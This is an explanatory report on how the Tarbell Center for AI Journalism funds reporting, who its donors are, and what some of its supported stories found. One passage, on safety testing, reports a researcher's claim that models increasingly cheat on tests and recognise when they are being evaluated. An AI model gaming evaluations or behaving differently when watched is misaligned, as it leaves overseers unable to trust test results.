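# Reporting by Tarbell fellows and grantees on AI companies, AI policy and AI risk

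## How Tarbell pays for reporting and who decides what is written

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism is a San Francisco nonprofit that pays journalists to report on artificial intelligence. Cillian Crosson, its executive director, started it in 2022 as a fellowship for early-career reporters. Tarbell now pays the salaries of reporters inside established newsrooms, gives grants for single stories and, since October 2026, gives larger sums to whole news teams and programs. The reporting covers frontier AI companies (those that build the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), the politics of regulating them, and the harm that AI does or might do. Most of the money comes from donors who worry about AI risk, meaning possible large-scale harm from advanced AI through misuse or loss of human control. OpenAI has complained to at least one newsroom about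 this source of funding. How much the source matters depends partly on who chooses the reporters, the subjects and the wording, which varies with the type of Tarbell funding.

### How a fellow's story comes about

A Tarbell fellow is a reporter whom Tarbell pays during a nine-month newsroom placement. According to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*, applications for the 2027-28 class opened on September 28, 2026 and closed on November 22. Applicants do a work test in December or January. Tarbell interviews them in January and February, the newsrooms whose editors will assign their work interview them in February and March, and the class is final by late March. Tarbell's stated criteria are "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, an article critical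 of the program.

From early June to early August, fellows take a full-time remote course in AI and journalism, with guest lectures and graded assignments. They then spend a week together at a summit. Tarbell sets the curriculum, so training is when it most directly influences how fellows understand the subject.

In September each fellow moves to a host newsroom, whose editors direct the fellow's stories until the following May. Past hosts include CBS News, TIME, *MIT Technology Review* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. Fellows at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media, the parent company of The Verge, work under the outlet's own editors and not under Tarbell, according to people familiar with the arrangements who would not speak on the record (Tani 2025, *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*). Tani reported that fellows at The Verge are largely in the position of junior employees.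 Even the Washington Examiner acknowledges that fellows' stories go through the same fact-checking as everything else their hosts publish. A host can also end the arrangement. Semafor, which ran Tani's article, took on a fellow in 2025 and dropped the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

Fellows' pay has risen quickly. For 2027-28, it ranges from $75,000 to $120,000, depending on experience and the cost of living in the host city. Senior fellows, who need at least seven years of professional experience, receive $115,000 to $135,000. *Tarbell Center fellowship applications are now open* (Roush, 2026) gives the same figures. For the previous class, Talking Biz News listed $60,000 to $80,000, and $90,000 to $110,000 for senior fellows. In 2024 the maximum was $50,000. Placements can also be extended by a year, and Tarbell has paid for some of these extensions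 itself.

### Grants, residencies and an in-house publication

A Tarbell grantee is a freelance or staff journalist who receives money for a particular piece of reporting. The most recent call, which Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting*, published in June, offered $1,000 to $20,000. The money can cover any reporting cost, including the journalist's own time, and journalists anywhere in the world can apply. The call also named the subjects that Tarbell wanted:

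- accountability reporting on frontier AI companies
- AI policy and politics
- explainers and analysis
- AI in government and militaries
- effects on labor
- AI developments in China

According to a summary by Granted AI, a directory of funding opportunities, the selection criteria favor likely impact, reach among influential audiences, journalistic experience and a feasible plan. A panel of journalists evaluates the applications. Creative Writing News names five members, including Sharon Weinberger of the *Wall Street Journal*, Timothy B. Lee of the newsletter Understanding AI, and Casey Newton, founder of the technology newsletter Platformer. Its notice describes the panel as independent, but one of the five, Shakeel Hashim, edits Tarbell's own publication.

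When Tarbell awards a grant, it is also choosing a subject, because applicants come with a story in mind and the panel decides whether to fund it. Fellows join a newsroom without a story, and the editors there decide what they cover. In both cases, Tarbell gives up control after choosing whom to support.

Residencies are fewer and less structured, and give senior journalists time and resources for in-depth work on AI. Tarbell's 2025 appeal for donations on Manifund, a website where charitable projects raise money, lists three residents by then. Yi-Ling Liu, formerly China editor at *Rest of World*, was covering AI in China. Nathaniel Popper, a former *New York Times* technology correspondent, spent six months researching AI and exploring possible projects before he joined Bloomberg as an editor. Hashim, a former news editor at *The Economist*, turned his 2024 residency into a permanent job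 running Transformer, Tarbell's in-house publication about AI for people in government and industry.

Tarbell publishes Transformer itself, with no host newsroom in between, but Transformer's staff claim editorial independence from both Tarbell and the donors. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* states a belief that there is a "non-negligible chance" that society is close to developing AI that would radically reshape it, and that such AI could pose risks to society as a whole. The publication covers AI "through that lens" but promises room for disagreement. In September 2025 it had a little over 6,000 subscribers, and Tarbell hoped to increase that to more than 40,000.

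### From five fellows to a $10 million fund

Tarbell picked its first class of five full-time fellows, in 2023, from more than 950 candidates. According to an early funding proposal on Manifund, three went to TIME and one to Coda, while the fifth freelanced with *The New Yorker*. One of the five expected to make a career of covering global development and another of covering nuclear policy; Tarbell did not restrict the fellowship to AI until the 2024 class. The Washington Examiner counted seven fellows in that class and 16 in the 2025 class. By September 2025, Tarbell reported 25 fellowship placements and more than 25 grant-funded projects in total.

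At that point it was asking donors for $6.4 million to expand, including $500,000 for a pilot that would give money directly to newsrooms in 2026. A year later, on October 4, Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, first reported that Tarbell would spend $10 million on institutional grants by the end of 2027, twenty times the amount proposed for the pilot. Each institutional grant funds a whole newsroom, team or series. The first two recipients are NPR's Power and Influence team, which gets $250,000 to cover how AI intersects with politics and money, and "Machine Gods", which gets $480,000. Newton and Kevin Roose, who previously hosted the *New York Times* podcast "Hard Fork", make "Machine Gods", a twice-weekly video show, in partnership with NPR. Newton, who has been a judge of Tarbell's reporting grants, is therefore also a beneficiary of its largest announced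 institutional grant.

Those awards total $730,000, so more than nine-tenths of the fund was unallocated at the launch. The deadline for the current round is December 11, 2026, according to Roush (2026) in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*. The priorities overlap heavily with those of the reporting grants but also include lobbying and campaign finance, AI incidents, policy in Britain and the European Union, and AI's "transformative potential". Grants will normally be between $50,000 and $500,000, though Tarbell may make a few of several million dollars.

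*Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), an AI-drafted, staff-edited summary of Tani's report, puts Tarbell's giving over the previous four years at about $400,000. That cannot include fellows' pay, since sixteen fellows at half the $70,000 maximum that Tarbell advertised in 2025 would cost $560,000 in a single year. The figure probably covers only reporting grants, and it looks low even for those, because Tarbell planned to award $350,000 in such grants in 2025.

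### Who funds Tarbell

Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, is the fullest public record of Tarbell's income. It lists 17 grants totaling $25,993,457 between 2022 and 2026.

| Funder | Number of grants | Share of total | Amount (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 5 | 89% | $23.10 |
| Jaan Tallinn | 3 | 8% | $2.11 |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | 1 | 2% | $0.59 |
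| Future of Life Institute | 1 | 1% | $0.15 |
| Seven smaller donors | 7 | under 1% | $0.04 |

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is a foundation that gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and his latest grant, of $807,000, came in September 2026. The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of AI. The "EA" in the third name stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. Many of its members treat AI risk as a priority. Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund also have close ties to the movement.

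The Future of Life Institute's own records match this exactly. Its *Tarbell* (2025) lists $150,000, and the description shows that the money was for the reporting grants, not the fellowship. The grant was to support reporting on "current & future harms from AI", so in this case a donor did specify a subject, though a broad one.

The largest entry is harder to confirm. *Training for Good*, a grant page from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation Good Ventures, records $999,000 in September 2023, about 4 percent of the $23.1 million in the database. An earlier version from Open Philanthropy listed the same grant at $575,000, so the funder raised it after the first announcement. The money went to Training for Good, the organisation where Crosson launched the fellowship, and part of it was for that organisation's general running costs. Coefficient Giving is clearly the dominant donor, since Tarbell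 itself names the foundation as its largest, but the exact 89 percent depends on Manifund's count. According to the grant page, the foundation funded the fellowship as part of its work on "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction".

The database's total is slightly off in both directions. It still includes $28,650 that six of the seven smaller donors gave through Manifund. Tarbell returned that money in September 2026 because Manifund had decided to hire Caroline Ellison, the former head of the failed crypto trading firm Alameda Research. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* also lists seven donors that the database omits, including the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, but doesn't give amounts. About $26 million, nearly all of it from two sources, is a safe estimate.

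### The firewalls and the disclosure rules

According to Abu-Fadel, Crosson describes two firewalls, one that stops donors from influencing Tarbell's work and another that stops Tarbell from influencing the work of the newsrooms it funds. In a 2025 statement to Tani, he said that "Tarbell never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's director of communications and a former executive editor of TIME, told Tani that the foundation likewise has no involvement in coverage decisions. Tarbell's terms for institutional grants leave editorial decisions entirely with the recipient. Roose, whose show Tarbell now pays for, told Semafor that Tarbell did not interfere in editorial decisions when Newton worked with it earlier through Platformer, though his account is second-hand.

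These rules apply after Tarbell has provided the money. They do not cover the earlier steps, in which Tarbell screens fellows, teaches them for a summer, and chooses which subjects and projects to fund.

Tarbell publishes the names of donors who give more than $10,000 and refuses anonymous gifts above that amount. It also asks partner newsrooms to disclose its support, usually in a note in or beside the story. The newsroom decides whether and when to run the note. NBC News, for example, added one to a fellow's story about OpenAI only after publication. Transformer's own rule is to tell readers whenever it reports on one of its funders or interviews someone who works for one.

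### How to tell which stories Tarbell paid for

A disclosure note is the surest sign that Tarbell supported a story, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it didn't. Readers can also identify fellows' stories by matching bylines with placements. Tarbell has named many of its fellows and their hosts, including Harry Booth at TIME, Aisha Down at *The Guardian*, Rocket Drew at The Information and Vincent Chow at the *South China Morning Post*. A story is Tarbell-supported if a fellow wrote it for the host during the placement, but not if the fellow wrote it after Tarbell stopped paying, however much the training helped. Grant-funded stories are harder to identify this way, because the grantee may be a freelancer with one piece in an outlet that has no other link to Tarbell. For those, readers mostly depend on the disclosure note or Tarbell's own lists.

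The most convenient of those lists is on Tarbell's 2025 fundraising page, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, under the heading "Stories we're proud to have supported". Its twelve entries range from an explainer in *Le Monde* on evaluating the safety of AI models to a WIRED piece about AI gambling agents, and it does not mark which are by fellows and which are by grantees. Tarbell chose them from the work of more than 50 journalists to persuade people to donate, and the list stops before the 2025 fellows had written most of their stories. It is a fair guide to the work Tarbell most wants known, but it does not show what fellows typically write or how much of the coverage is critical of AI companies. The Washington Examiner reviewed the articles of the whole 2025 class, but it named the most frequent topics without giving counts, so its review does not show this either.

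## Stories about AI companies and the safety of their models

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In October 2025, a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits critical of the company in the preceding months. According to the article, *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025), the nonprofits considered the demands overly broad and saw them as intimidation. OpenAI issued all the subpoenas as part of its court fight with Elon Musk and suggested that the nonprofits were connected to him in some way.

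Tani credits NBC with breaking the news, but part of it was already public. A day earlier, *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) had described a viral post by Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety nonprofit Encode. Calvin said OpenAI had served two subpoenas in early August, one addressed to Encode and one to him personally. NBC's main addition was the scale, but its story also showed that OpenAI's critics were not all AI safety groups. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, a philanthropy, told NBC that her organization had criticized OpenAI because the company was "effectively one of the largest nonprofit entities in history", with assets it had built up for a charitable purpose.

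The lawsuit behind the subpoenas is about that same purpose. Musk helped start OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and founded a competing AI company in 2023. He first sued in February 2024, withdrew the suit in June without explanation and filed a new one in August, according to Fortune (2025). The new suit made four main arguments, including that OpenAI and its partner Microsoft had broken antitrust law. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected three of the four and left for trial the question of whether OpenAI had made a binding contract with Musk. Musk claimed that he had donated on the condition that OpenAI be open source and remain a nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

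In its April 2025 countersuit, OpenAI (2025) accused Musk of a campaign of attacks that included a "fake takeover bid", and asked the court to stop him. OpenAI has also said on its website that Musk runs a smear campaign through intermediaries. The countersuit made Musk's treatment of the company part of the case, so evidence that he was secretly paying its critics could have been relevant.

Calvin said that OpenAI also demanded his communications with California lawmakers and former OpenAI employees about SB 53, a California AI transparency law that Encode had helped draft. The company also wanted to know who funded Encode and whether it had been in contact with Musk, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, said he had received a nearly identical subpoena.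 It demanded all his communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups. Field (2025) reported in The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* that Johnston is the group's only employee. He learned of the subpoena one evening in August, when his roommate messaged him that a man was at their door with legal documents.

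Both men denied having Musk's backing. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to its staff, and Johnston wrote that if OpenAI had only asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". Calvin thought OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext to scare off supporters of SB 53. Johnston pointed to the timing, since the attorneys general of California and Delaware were about to decide whether to approve OpenAI's restructuring into a for-profit company that could be worth $500 billion. His group had raised concerns about the plan in an open letter, and he wondered whether OpenAI wanted to bury the group in paperwork in the weeks before the decision.

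Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied any intimidation. He said that Encode had sided with Musk early in the lawsuit, that OpenAI was looking for conflicts of interest or ties to competitors, and that having a sheriff deliver a subpoena, as happened to Calvin, was standard procedure. He also said that OpenAI had never opposed SB 53 and had only submitted comments on harmonizing it with other standards. Calvin says that OpenAI wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom asking him to exempt any company that worked with the federal government on AI evaluation, and that this would have gutted the law. In a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, Calvin wrote that he "literally laughed out loud" when another OpenAI executive, Chris Lehane, said the company had "worked to improve the bill".

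Kwon's explanation best fits the questions about Encode's funders and its contact with Musk, which follow directly from OpenAI's theory of the case. Encode's conversations with lawmakers about SB 53 are relevant only if Musk was behind the bill, which Calvin denied. The same goes for The Midas Project's emails with journalists. In a separate article, The Decoder reported a broader reason from Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, who said the company wanted to know whether the groups' backers held "direct equity stakes in competitors". That would justify asking about funders even if Musk wasn't involved, but it doesn't explain the demand for communications about SB 53.

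Some of the criticism came from inside the company. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", and that he might be risking his career by saying so. He agreed that Musk was "out to get us" and that OpenAI had a legitimate interest in AI regulation, but he objected to tactics that would make the company "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". His criticism is harder to dismiss than the nonprofits' because he accepted most of OpenAI's account of its situation and had nothing obvious to gain. Calvin, in the same post that accused OpenAI of intimidation, praised its safety research and said he used its products.

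Kwon acknowledged the subpoenas, the central fact in NBC's story, and disputed only their purpose. OpenAI complained to NBC that Tarbell had paid the reporter, but according to Tani it did not object to the reporting itself.

OpenAI completed the restructuring the same month, and by June 2026 PBS had reported that a jury had thrown out Musk's suit. Other nonprofits remained uneasy, and the Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the subpoenas among the reasons. It also lists that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit side of the new structure, shares all but one of its board members with the company and does not have to give away a minimum share of its assets each year.

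Tani, who had doubts about the arrangement, wrote that fellows had produced "legitimately newsworthy scoops". He said that some of their work was critical of both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, and that some was positive about AI. He gave no examples.

### Can anyone test whether a model is safe?

Several stories on Tarbell's own list cover the more technical problem of finding out what a model can do before it is released to the public. In the earliest, *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, Henshall (2024) reported for TIME in March 2024 that governments and companies were relying on safety tests that were "far from ready". Tarbell probably supported the story through a fellowship, because most of the 2023 fellows went to TIME.

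Beth Barnes, one of the people Henshall interviewed, runs Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. She told TIME that chatbots were "vast alien intelligences" and that testers were "just playing with a tiny bit on the surface". If she is right, a test that finds no dangerous abilities is weak evidence that a model has none, because the testers may not have found the right way to ask.

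More than two years later, the headline is still true, though partly for new reasons. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), testers sometimes get days with a model when they used to get weeks. Many must share a single connection with other testers, and they reach its usage limits before they can run a thorough evaluation. Tests of models' security skills now need so much computing power that good ones are becoming too expensive to build.

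Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and are learning to recognize when someone is evaluating them. If a model behaves well because it has noticed the test, testers learn little about how it will behave afterwards. While Barnes worried in 2024 about abilities that testers had failed to uncover, Chan worries that the model's behavior during the test may itself be misleading. A longer test of the same kind would not necessarily fix that.

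Tarbell also supported two pieces from 2025 or earlier on how testing works, the *Le Monde* explainer on evaluating model safety and "How to build a better AI benchmark" in *MIT Technology Review*. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks that researchers use to compare models' scores. A third piece listed on Tarbell's fundraising page, "Agentic AI has companies excited—and security experts freaked out" in *Fast Company*, covered agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Agents make testing more urgent because a chatbot's mistake is usually a bad answer that a person can ignore, while an agent may already have acted on its mistake.

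### AI and engineered pandemics

Some of the dangers that such tests are meant to catch are biological. In August 2024, Pillay (2024) reported in TIME that public health and legal experts at Stanford and Johns Hopkins had called for oversight of certain biological AI models. The story, *AI Could One Day Engineer a Pandemic, Experts Warn*, is also on Tarbell's list.

Much of the story's case for worry rests on history. Several countries experimented with biological weapons during the Second World War, and Japan used plague and typhoid against Chinese cities. The United States and the Soviet Union later ran large programs, before most of the world agreed to ban such weapons in 1972. The treaty has largely worked, but it binds only governments, not terrorists. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo repeatedly tried to make and release anthrax and other agents, but failed because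 it lacked the technical expertise. Experts told TIME that future AI systems could supply that expertise.

The Aum Shinrikyo case is good evidence that some groups want to cause mass death and that a lack of skill has stopped at least one of them. It is weaker evidence about AI, because how much a model would have helped depends on whether the cult lacked knowledge, which a model can explain, or practical laboratory skill, which is harder to learn from a model. The headline's "could one day" is about as strong a claim as the history supports.

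The size of the risk is "hotly debated", according to Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026). The article reports that the advances that make this a promising time for medicine also raise the danger of a lethal human-made pathogen, whether by accident or on purpose. Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's response to COVID, told Axios that only "a very small tweak" separates designing a gene therapy from making a virus more harmful. Jha has since founded a company that aims to detect new biological threats, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

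The oversight that the Stanford and Johns Hopkins experts wanted has proved hard to design. One option is for the companies that make DNA and RNA for laboratories to screen their orders. Many already do so voluntarily, but Microsoft found that AI-generated sequences for toxic proteins could get past the checks, according to Scientific American. Patches to the screening software have since reduced the weakness but not removed it.

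Another option is to keep dangerous data out of the models. Allison Berke of the research organization RAND told Scientific American that nobody yet knows how a model's training data translates into what the model can do. If a model needs data on flu viruses specifically to recreate the 1918 pandemic strain, withholding that data would be a fairly modest precaution. But if it could work out the strain from a general collection of viral genomes, regulators would have to restrict far more of the data that ordinary biologists use.

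## Stories about governments, regulation and harm to people

### A US agency and Grok

Governments buy AI systems as well as regulate them. On July 10, 2025, FedScoop's *Grok for gov?* reported that staff at the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the US government's purchasing, seemed about to test Grok 3. Grok is the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The evidence was publicly visible on GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss code.

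GSA apparently ran a GitHub page for a project called "10x-ai-sandbox", a secure space for federal agencies to try out AI models. One section was titled "Introduce Grok 3". In a post from that Tuesday, someone who appeared to be a GSA employee was struggling to get into Grok 3 for testing. Several names on the page matched people who worked with the agency.

The GitHub page showed only that staff wanted to try Grok, along with versions of Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama. Two unnamed people told FedScoop that Grok had recently been approved for GSAi, a tool GSA was building to give federal workers access to several models. Another official played this down, comparing a new model to one more option on a menu and saying that being available didn't make it good. The headline claimed only "interest", which the GitHub page was enough to support.

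GSA did not deny the story. A spokesperson said the agency was evaluating several AI products and welcomed any American company that accepted its terms. Grok had posted antisemitic statements on Musk's social network X that same week. The GitHub page disappeared after the story came out. FedScoop disclosed support from Tarbell but did not specify whether it was a grant or a fellowship.

Within days, xAI announced "Grok for Government". The company said it had a Defense Department contract and that any federal agency could now buy its products through GSA, FedScoop reported. But Grok was missing when GSA launched USAi, its governmentwide AI platform, in August. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* reported that GSA employees had met xAI representatives on June 4, and that an xAI service agreement on the website of Carahsoft, which resells technology to the government, included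 the words "GSA Approved 6.26.25". Carahsoft had since dropped xAI from its federal listings.

Yet Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, said in August that his team still had to evaluate Grok 3 and 4 before taking the results to a safety board. The approval unnamed sources described in July therefore probably covered the terms of sale or an early stage of review, not the model's safety. Wired's sources gave a simpler reason for the delay, saying GSA had dropped a planned partnership with xAI because of the antisemitic posts. GSA told FedScoop that a model's absence from the platform was not final.

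In September, GSA (2025) announced that agencies could buy Grok for 42 cents each, its cheapest and longest AI deal so far. More than 30 advocacy groups had urged the White House budget office to keep Grok out of federal systems, and several Democratic lawmakers had pressed GSA about it, according to Fortune (2025). A year later the US military added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its AI platform, according to a notice from the Air Force Personnel Center. FedScoop's discovery gave critics a few months' warning of the purchase but did not prevent it, and the delay seems to have been caused by Grok itself rather than by the reporting.

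### Anduril in Britain

"AI weapons for Westminster?" also concerns military buyers. It covers efforts by Anduril, an American maker of autonomous weapons and surveillance systems, to win business in Britain. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism and Politico published it with a Tarbell grant before the autumn of 2025, and Manifund lists it among Tarbell's grant projects.

Reporting by other newsrooms shows why Anduril was a reasonable subject. Palmer Luckey founded the company in 2017 with backing from Peter Thiel, a Republican donor and co-founder of the data company Palantir. Its main product is Lattice, AI software that connects to the company's hardware and that the United States uses to monitor its borders. Anduril set up its British subsidiary in 2019, and by 2023 the Ministry of Defence had awarded the company £17 million to help protect the armed forces, according to PoliticsHome.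 Byline Times (2025) reported that the Edinburgh investment firm Baillie Gifford had joined a £1.2 billion funding round. Anduril planned to use that money to build tens of thousands of autonomous weapons.

The British government has continued to work with Anduril. In March 2025 it announced a £30 million deal for the company to supply drones to Ukraine and called it "Anglo-American". A government briefing note that openDemocracy obtained for *Anduril* put the company's staff at only about 40, presumably counting Britain alone. The ministry has since chosen Anduril as one of four firms for its "wingman" drone project, and a Treasury minister and a defence minister visited the company's British arm in July 2026.

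The questions about Britain's dealings with Anduril are more about procurement than AI. Readers need to know who owns the company, how many jobs its contracts support and whether ministers describe it accurately. Reporters ask the same about any large defense contractor. Anduril differs in selling weapons that can act with less human control, so the contracts also commit Britain to that kind of warfare.

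### The fines that Clearview AI never paid

In April 2025, a Tarbell grant paid for an investigation into an American company that ignored fines from European regulators. *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), by the Greek newsroom Solomon and Italy's IrpiMedia, found that Clearview AI had paid none of the roughly €100 million in penalties.

Clearview copies billions of photographs from social media, news sites and other web pages without asking the people in them. It turns the faces into a searchable database and sells access, mainly to police. An officer can submit one image, such as a security camera still, and get back other pictures of the same person and the pages they came from. Regulators in several countries concluded that this broke the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, and ordered the company to delete Europeans'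 data. Greece's data protection authority fined it €20 million in July 2022, then the authority's largest penalty against a private company.

The fines were already public, but Solomon reported how Greece tried to deliver one. The GDPR requires a foreign company that handles Europeans' data to appoint a representative in the EU, and Clearview never did. The Greek authority therefore sent its notice through the Foreign Ministry to the consulate in New York, where Clearview lists its legal address. According to an internal consular document from September 2024, more than two years after the ruling, no one from the company had come to collect it. Italy tried the same route and is still waiting for a reply. Its state lawyers suggested hiring an American law firm.

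A spokesperson for the Greek authority confirmed by email that it could not start collecting the fine because Clearview had no economic activity in Europe. Two sources said the authority had considered a reprimand but chose the maximum fine for its symbolic value. "We don't expect to get the payment," one official told Solomon privately.

A larger fine would not have helped. A 2021 study for the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, had already found that the United States and many other countries do not enforce foreign administrative penalties without a treaty, and no such treaty exists. Google, Amazon and Meta do pay attention to European regulators, but they have offices and assets in the EU.

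Clearview did not answer the reporters' questions, or a formal request from one of them to know what data it held on that person. During the Dutch case in 2024, its chief legal officer, Jack Mulcaire, said the company had no offices or customers in the EU and did nothing that would bring it under the GDPR. This is a weak legal argument, since the GDPR covers foreign companies that process the data of people in the EU. Clearview's former chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, has said that the company cannot tell from a photo whether someone is French, which amounts to accepting that French people are in the database. Even so, Europe has so far been able to do little about Clearview.

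Two of the article's arguments are less convincing. It argues that Clearview contradicted its legal stance by claiming to have deleted certain data in a German case, but a company can delete data without accepting that it had to. Relying largely on an earlier Mother Jones investigation, the article also suggests that Ton-That's ties to Donald Trump's movement may have encouraged the company's defiance. Clearview was already ignoring French orders in 2021, when Joe Biden was president, so the lack of a treaty explains its behavior better.

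Some regulators have looked for ways around the problem. The Dutch authority warned organizations in the Netherlands that they could face penalties for using Clearview. It also confirmed to Solomon that it was investigating whether the company's directors were personally liable. It would not release its correspondence with Clearview, and said even the file names would reveal too much.

The privacy groups that brought the original complaints had hoped to replace isolated national cases with a joint European approach, according to Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*. Regulators now talk to one another informally, but each still has to enforce its decisions under its own country's law.

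Since the article, Clearview has lost an appeal brought by the British regulator, as Briefly's *Clearview AI faces criminal heat for ignoring EU data fines* reports. A tribunal had first sided with the company, and the regulator argued that the tribunal had wrongly extended foreign states' legal immunity to their private contractors. Clearview replied that such contractors were only 20 percent of its clients, according to Biometric Update. The Briefly summary also describes a criminal complaint by Noyb, an Austrian privacy group that Solomon had interviewed. The complaint says the French, Greek, Italian and Dutch fines are still unpaid. A criminal case could put pressure on individual executives, unlike a fine against a company with no presence in the country. Noyb had been filing complaints against Clearview for years, so the article probably didn't prompt this one.

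Clearview is also no longer the only company of its kind. PimEyes sells face searches to the public and denies that it processes biometric data. Experts believe it is registered in Belize, which would put it out of reach of even a treaty between Europe and the United States. IrpiMedia tested other services that matched faces to police mugshots and sex offender registries, and some of these services took payment in cryptocurrency.

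### State attorneys general and OpenAI

American states have an advantage over the Greek regulator because the companies they want to question are in the same country. "Attorneys General Reprimand OpenAI for Child Safety", a story in The Information on Tarbell's list, is about states using that advantage. The story probably came from a fellowship, because Tarbell placed Rocket Drew at The Information as a fellow.

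The headline fits a warning that the attorneys general of California and Delaware issued in September 2025. The Associated Press also covered it in *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*, which appeared on the public radio site WHYY. The two officials had unusual influence over OpenAI because they were then deciding whether to approve its restructuring. In an earlier letter, dated August 25, a group of attorneys general had told AI companies, "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it." They also admitted that regulators had been slow to respond to the harms of earlier technologies.

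The Associated Press ended its report with its own disclosure that a licensing deal gives OpenAI access to part of the AP's text archive. The two accounts therefore came from one newsroom with a financial link to OpenAI and another with a link to Tarbell.

After earlier warnings from the states, several attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI on June 12, 2026, for internal documents on the safety of minors, its handling of user data and its advertising, according to the ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*. The investigation came as OpenAI was preparing to go public. OpenAI said it took the concerns seriously, would respond "constructively" and already had measures in place to protect users, according to Fortune (2026). Critics have accused ChatGPT of encouraging people who were thinking about suicide or crime.

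The Information reported on a decision officials had already made, so it deserves little credit for the investigation that followed. FedScoop and Solomon both found things the agencies involved had not announced.

### Energy, gambling and China

Tarbell's list also includes stories less directly about regulation. A grant supported "Power Hungry", *MIT Technology Review*'s project on AI and the future of energy. AI's demand for electricity can affect even people who never use AI. WIRED's "Meet the Guys Betting Big on AI Gambling Agents" is about people trying to make money from AI systems that gamble. Agents that handle real money raise some of the same security concerns as the *Fast Company* story.

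The third, in *The Guardian*, profiles Song-Chun Zhu, an AI scientist who gave up a professorship in Los Angeles in 2020 to work in Beijing. The title quotes the reason he gave, "I have to do it".

The division between American and Chinese researchers has since become more formal. On March 26, 2026, Vincent Chow reported in the *South China Morning Post* that China was urging a boycott of a top American AI conference over a sanctions ban. The Hoover Institution included the story in a reading list on Chinese technology. Unlike the *Guardian* profile, which is about one man's choice, Chow's story is about governments making it harder for researchers to work together even if they want to. Tarbell had named Chow as a fellow at the paper by September 2025. If his placement began that month, Tarbell would still have been paying him when the story ran, but if it began a year earlier, Tarbell would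 have been paying him then only if it had extended the placement.

Roush (2025), in *Hart now covering AI for The Verge*, announced that a Tarbell senior fellowship was supporting Robert Hart's work as a London-based reporter. His subjects included AI in health and science, ethics, policy, safety threats and the frontier companies. With a beat this broad, Hart and his editors decide how to balance coverage of everyday harms and larger dangers.

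### How much of the reporting is about catastrophe?

Thirteen stories, not including Chow's, can be confidently tied to Tarbell: the twelve on the Tarbell Center's list and the NBC News story about OpenAI's subpoenas. The following count groups them by main subject.

| Main subject | Stories | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Present harm or ordinary accountability | FedScoop on Grok; the Bureau and Politico on Anduril; Solomon on Clearview; The Information on child safety; *MIT Technology Review* on energy; *Fast Company* on the security of agents; NBC News on subpoenas | 7 |
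| Safety testing | TIME; *Le Monde* | 2 |
| Catastrophic risk | TIME on engineered pandemics | 1 |
| Other | WIRED on gambling agents; *The Guardian* on Zhu; *MIT Technology Review* on benchmarks | 3 |

Only one of the thirteen stories is mainly about a catastrophe. The two on safety testing could also count, since the same tests look for both everyday failures and dangerous abilities, which would make three. Treating autonomous weapons and insecure agents as early forms of AI risk would move two more stories, leaving five about catastrophe and five about present harm and accountability. Present harm and accountability are therefore at least as common as catastrophe in this sample, but the size of the gap depends on how one classifies the borderline stories.

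The grant program's priorities also group present harms with future ones. Tarbell Center's *Fund in-depth reporting on AI and its impacts*, an earlier appeal, put both in one category and gave four examples: sexual deepfakes of children, cybersecurity, racial bias and biosecurity, of which only biosecurity is mostly about catastrophe.

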